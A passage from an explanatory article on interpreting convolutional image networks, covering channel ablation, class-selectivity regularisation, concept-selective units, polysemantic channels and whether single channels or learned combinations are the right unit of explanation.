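Training methods also affect how much a single channel can explain. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the fifth-layer channels in each training step, ablating a single channel in that layer harmed individual classes much less, and far fewer of the layer's channels matched a concept. But ablating a single channel in the fourth layer harmed individual classes more. Adding batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers also reduced the damage from single-channel ablations. A detector trained with either method might therefore have fewer channels like the bed channel, though this experiment tested only AlexNet.

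### Changing selectivity during training

Ablating a selective channel can't show whether the network needed to develop such channels in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\bar S.$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\bar S$ is channel selectivity averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

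For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they found:

| Training | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Selectivity penalised ($\alpha = -1$) | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Selectivity penalised more strongly ($\alpha = -3$) | 0.12 | No significant difference from ordinary training |

Even stronger penalties on selectivity did lower accuracy. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve accuracy, but it could reduce mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. With $\alpha = 5$, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

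A network might avoid the penalty by moving the same class information into combinations of channels. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved the information there. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the combinations' selectivity hardly changed, perhaps because these layers are so close to the class scores.

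These results show that a classifier can work well with channels that are much less selective than those it normally develops. They don't contradict the bed experiment, which tested a network that already had a bed channel. The difference between the two experiments is similar to that between retraining a network without a channel and ablating the channel after training. Leavitt and Morcos also changed class selectivity across the whole network, so they did not test whether channels need to respond to nameable features.

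### Groups of selective channels

Later studies moved from single classes to a wider range of concepts and tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, David Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that manipulating some interpretable units changed a network's behaviour. In that study, units important to many classes also tended to align more closely with concepts. This fits the earlier suggestion that a channel for a concept such as a wheel may contribute to several classes.

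Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that learn from images without class labels (*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*). Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words emerged anyway, and removing each group impaired recognition of a different set of categories. The researchers removed each group as a whole, so the results don't show how important each unit is.

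In the 2026 preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty examined 35 trained networks. They counted a unit as face-selective only if it responded significantly more strongly to faces than to each of the other categories, such as scenes, bodies and objects. They then used the networks' units to predict brain scans from people looking at photographs. Removing the selective units barely changed the predictions, but keeping only the selective units made them much worse.

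This preprint provides little evidence about ablation importance, although Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts importance for a task. Dipani and Ratan Murty measured how well the units predicted brain activity, not how well the networks recognised images. They also fitted a new prediction model after the removal, so other units with similar information could compensate for the loss.

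In the preprint, two standard image sets for finding face-, body- and scene-selective units identified very different units in the same networks. Units labelled "body-selective" seemed to depend heavily on surface cues such as exposed skin. A unit can therefore pass a strict test for responding to bodies and still respond mainly to something narrower. The same could happen with a "person" channel in a detector, so it makes sense to check its label on a second image set with varied clothing, poses and backgrounds.

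### Channels and a cat's tail

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) tried to show what each channel retains from a particular photograph. The method produces a picture by sending a channel's activations backwards through the network using gradients, with small learned corrections. In four convolutional classifiers, the pictures from single deep channels contained the whole scene instead of one isolated feature, but differed in colour, texture and the regions they emphasised.

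Shu then tested whether the emphasised regions predict a channel's effect. In one photograph of a Birman cat, he measured the share of each channel's picture energy (its squared pixel values) inside the tail region. If a picture has a total energy of 50 and 10 of it lies in the tail, the share is 0.2. He ranked the channels by this share and removed them in different orders on all test images of Birmans. After he had removed 70% of the channels, the average probability that the classifier gave to "Birman" was:

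| Order of removal | Probability of "Birman" |
|---|---|
| Largest tail share first | 0.61 |
| Smallest tail share first | 0.88 |
| Random (50 orders) | 0.83 |

The channels that emphasised the tail in one photograph were more important across the breed than randomly chosen ones. This links a visible region to a causal effect, but only for one breed and one reference image. Shu doesn't compare the tail with other parts of the cat in this test, so the ranking may have picked out channels that respond to the animal in general. The test also removed hundreds of channels together, so it can't show that any one of them is a tail channel.

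The pictures call for similar caution, because how much of the scene a channel seems to contain depends partly on how the researcher trains the corrections. Shu trained them so that the channels' pictures together reproduce the photograph, which may favour pictures that cover the whole scene. When he added a weak penalty for spread-out pictures, they became more concentrated and still reproduced the photograph about as well.

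### Important or not, interpretable or not

The experiments provide an example of each combination:

| | Clear preference for a feature or class | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablation does substantial damage** | The bed and waterfall channels in AlexNet (Zhou and colleagues) | Less selective channels in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network (Morcos and colleagues) |
| **Ablation does little damage** | Many highly selective units in the digit classifier (Morcos and colleagues) | Channels that are silent on every image, found in CIFAR-10 networks without batch normalisation (Morcos and colleagues) |

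A channel's place in the table depends on how importance and interpretability are measured. The bed channel is in the top row because removing it sharply lowers accuracy on two classes, but it would be in the bottom row if importance were measured only by overall accuracy. The early CIFAR-10 channels are in the right-hand column because they respond to many classes. Some of them may detect edges at a particular angle, which people can easily describe, so measuring interpretability by concepts instead of classes could move them to the left.

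Units in the lower left may be duplicates, like channels A and B in the four-channel detector. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues. In that study, ablating single units gave results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many units in sequence suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference in AlexNet. For each scene class, they repeatedly removed whichever fifth-layer channel lowered the class's accuracy most. The first five removals lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average and the first ten by more than 40, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. The paper doesn't describe choosing the channels on one set of images and measuring the losses on another, so these losses may be somewhat inflated.

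### Important channels without a nameable feature

A channel can be important because it supplies a constant, as channel D does in the four-channel detector, and such a channel shows no feature of the image.

An important channel can also carry a low-level signal that many later channels use. An early channel that responds to slight changes in brightness may help detect trucks, dogs and chairs. Its class selectivity would be close to 0, and people might struggle to guess which of two photographs activates it more, but removing it could still reduce accuracy on every class. Simple features are sometimes easy to name, though. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units that strongly preferred edges at one angle did more damage than removing units with a weaker preference.

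Polysemantic channels are harder to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose that channel P outputs 1 for wheels and for cat faces, and channel Q outputs 1 only for cat faces. A detector computes its truck score as

$$s = P - Q.$$

A wheel gives a score of 1, and a cat face gives 1 − 1 = 0 because the second channel cancels the unwanted response. Setting P to zero removes all the evidence for trucks, so P is essential. Yet the images that activate P most strongly are a mixture of vehicles and cats.

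If the top images happen to show only vehicles, P seems to respond only to wheels, even though it also responds to cats. The experimenter can check for this by sampling images from the whole range of activations, not just the highest. Measuring the effect of ablation separately on wheel images and cat images can also show how later layers use the two responses. With P removed, the truck score falls from 1 to 0 on wheel images and from 0 to −1 on cat images.

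### Is the channel the right unit?

In the example, neither P nor Q gives a full explanation, but the difference P − Q responds only to wheels. The main argument against explaining networks one channel at a time is that the features later layers use may be combinations of channels like this one. A network can represent more features than it has channels if each feature uses a different combination. Melander and colleagues similarly argue that networks compute through coordinated activity across many units.

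Sparse autoencoders, such as those Melander and colleagues trained, are one way to look for these combinations. Ideally, one learned pattern would represent wheels and another cat faces, with P contributing to both. Hu and colleagues report that such patterns can be easier to interpret than single neurons, citing work on language models.

In convolutional vision networks, the ResNet-50 experiment on contribution decomposition offers some support, because removing the groups of channels it identified could stop the network from recognizing one class while largely sparing others. But Melander and colleagues did not test whether people could name these patterns more easily than single channels. They also tested each pattern by removing whole channels, which can damage other patterns that share those channels. For example, zeroing P to remove the wheel pattern would also remove part of the cat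 signal.

The patterns are not a unique description of the network either. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that different sparse autoencoders can divide the same activity differently. In a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, individual features changed between training runs, although the overall space they covered remained similar. A channel, by contrast, has a fixed place in the trained network, so different researchers can study the same one.

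The bed and waterfall channels and the rotation test also provide direct evidence that some channels in classifiers carry clear features with causal effects. Other channels may have no clean meaning, and a learned combination of channels might be clearer still.

The evidence from detectors is more limited. In the R-CNN study by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, the filters most responsible for recognising a class were more likely than others to respond to a nameable part, although most did not. The dog channels in YOLOv6 had a recognisable feature and a measurable effect, but no one could have inferred from the name "dog" alone that they helped detect frisbees.

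Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. For a suspected wheel channel in a detector, an experimenter could first measure how much removing it lowers AP for trucks, cars and bicycles, then test whether a simple classifier can still recognise wheels from the remaining channels. If it can, those channels also contain information about wheels, and the next step is to remove that information too and see whether AP falls further. If AP fell sharply after the first ablation despite the remaining information, the detector depends on the wheel channel in particular.
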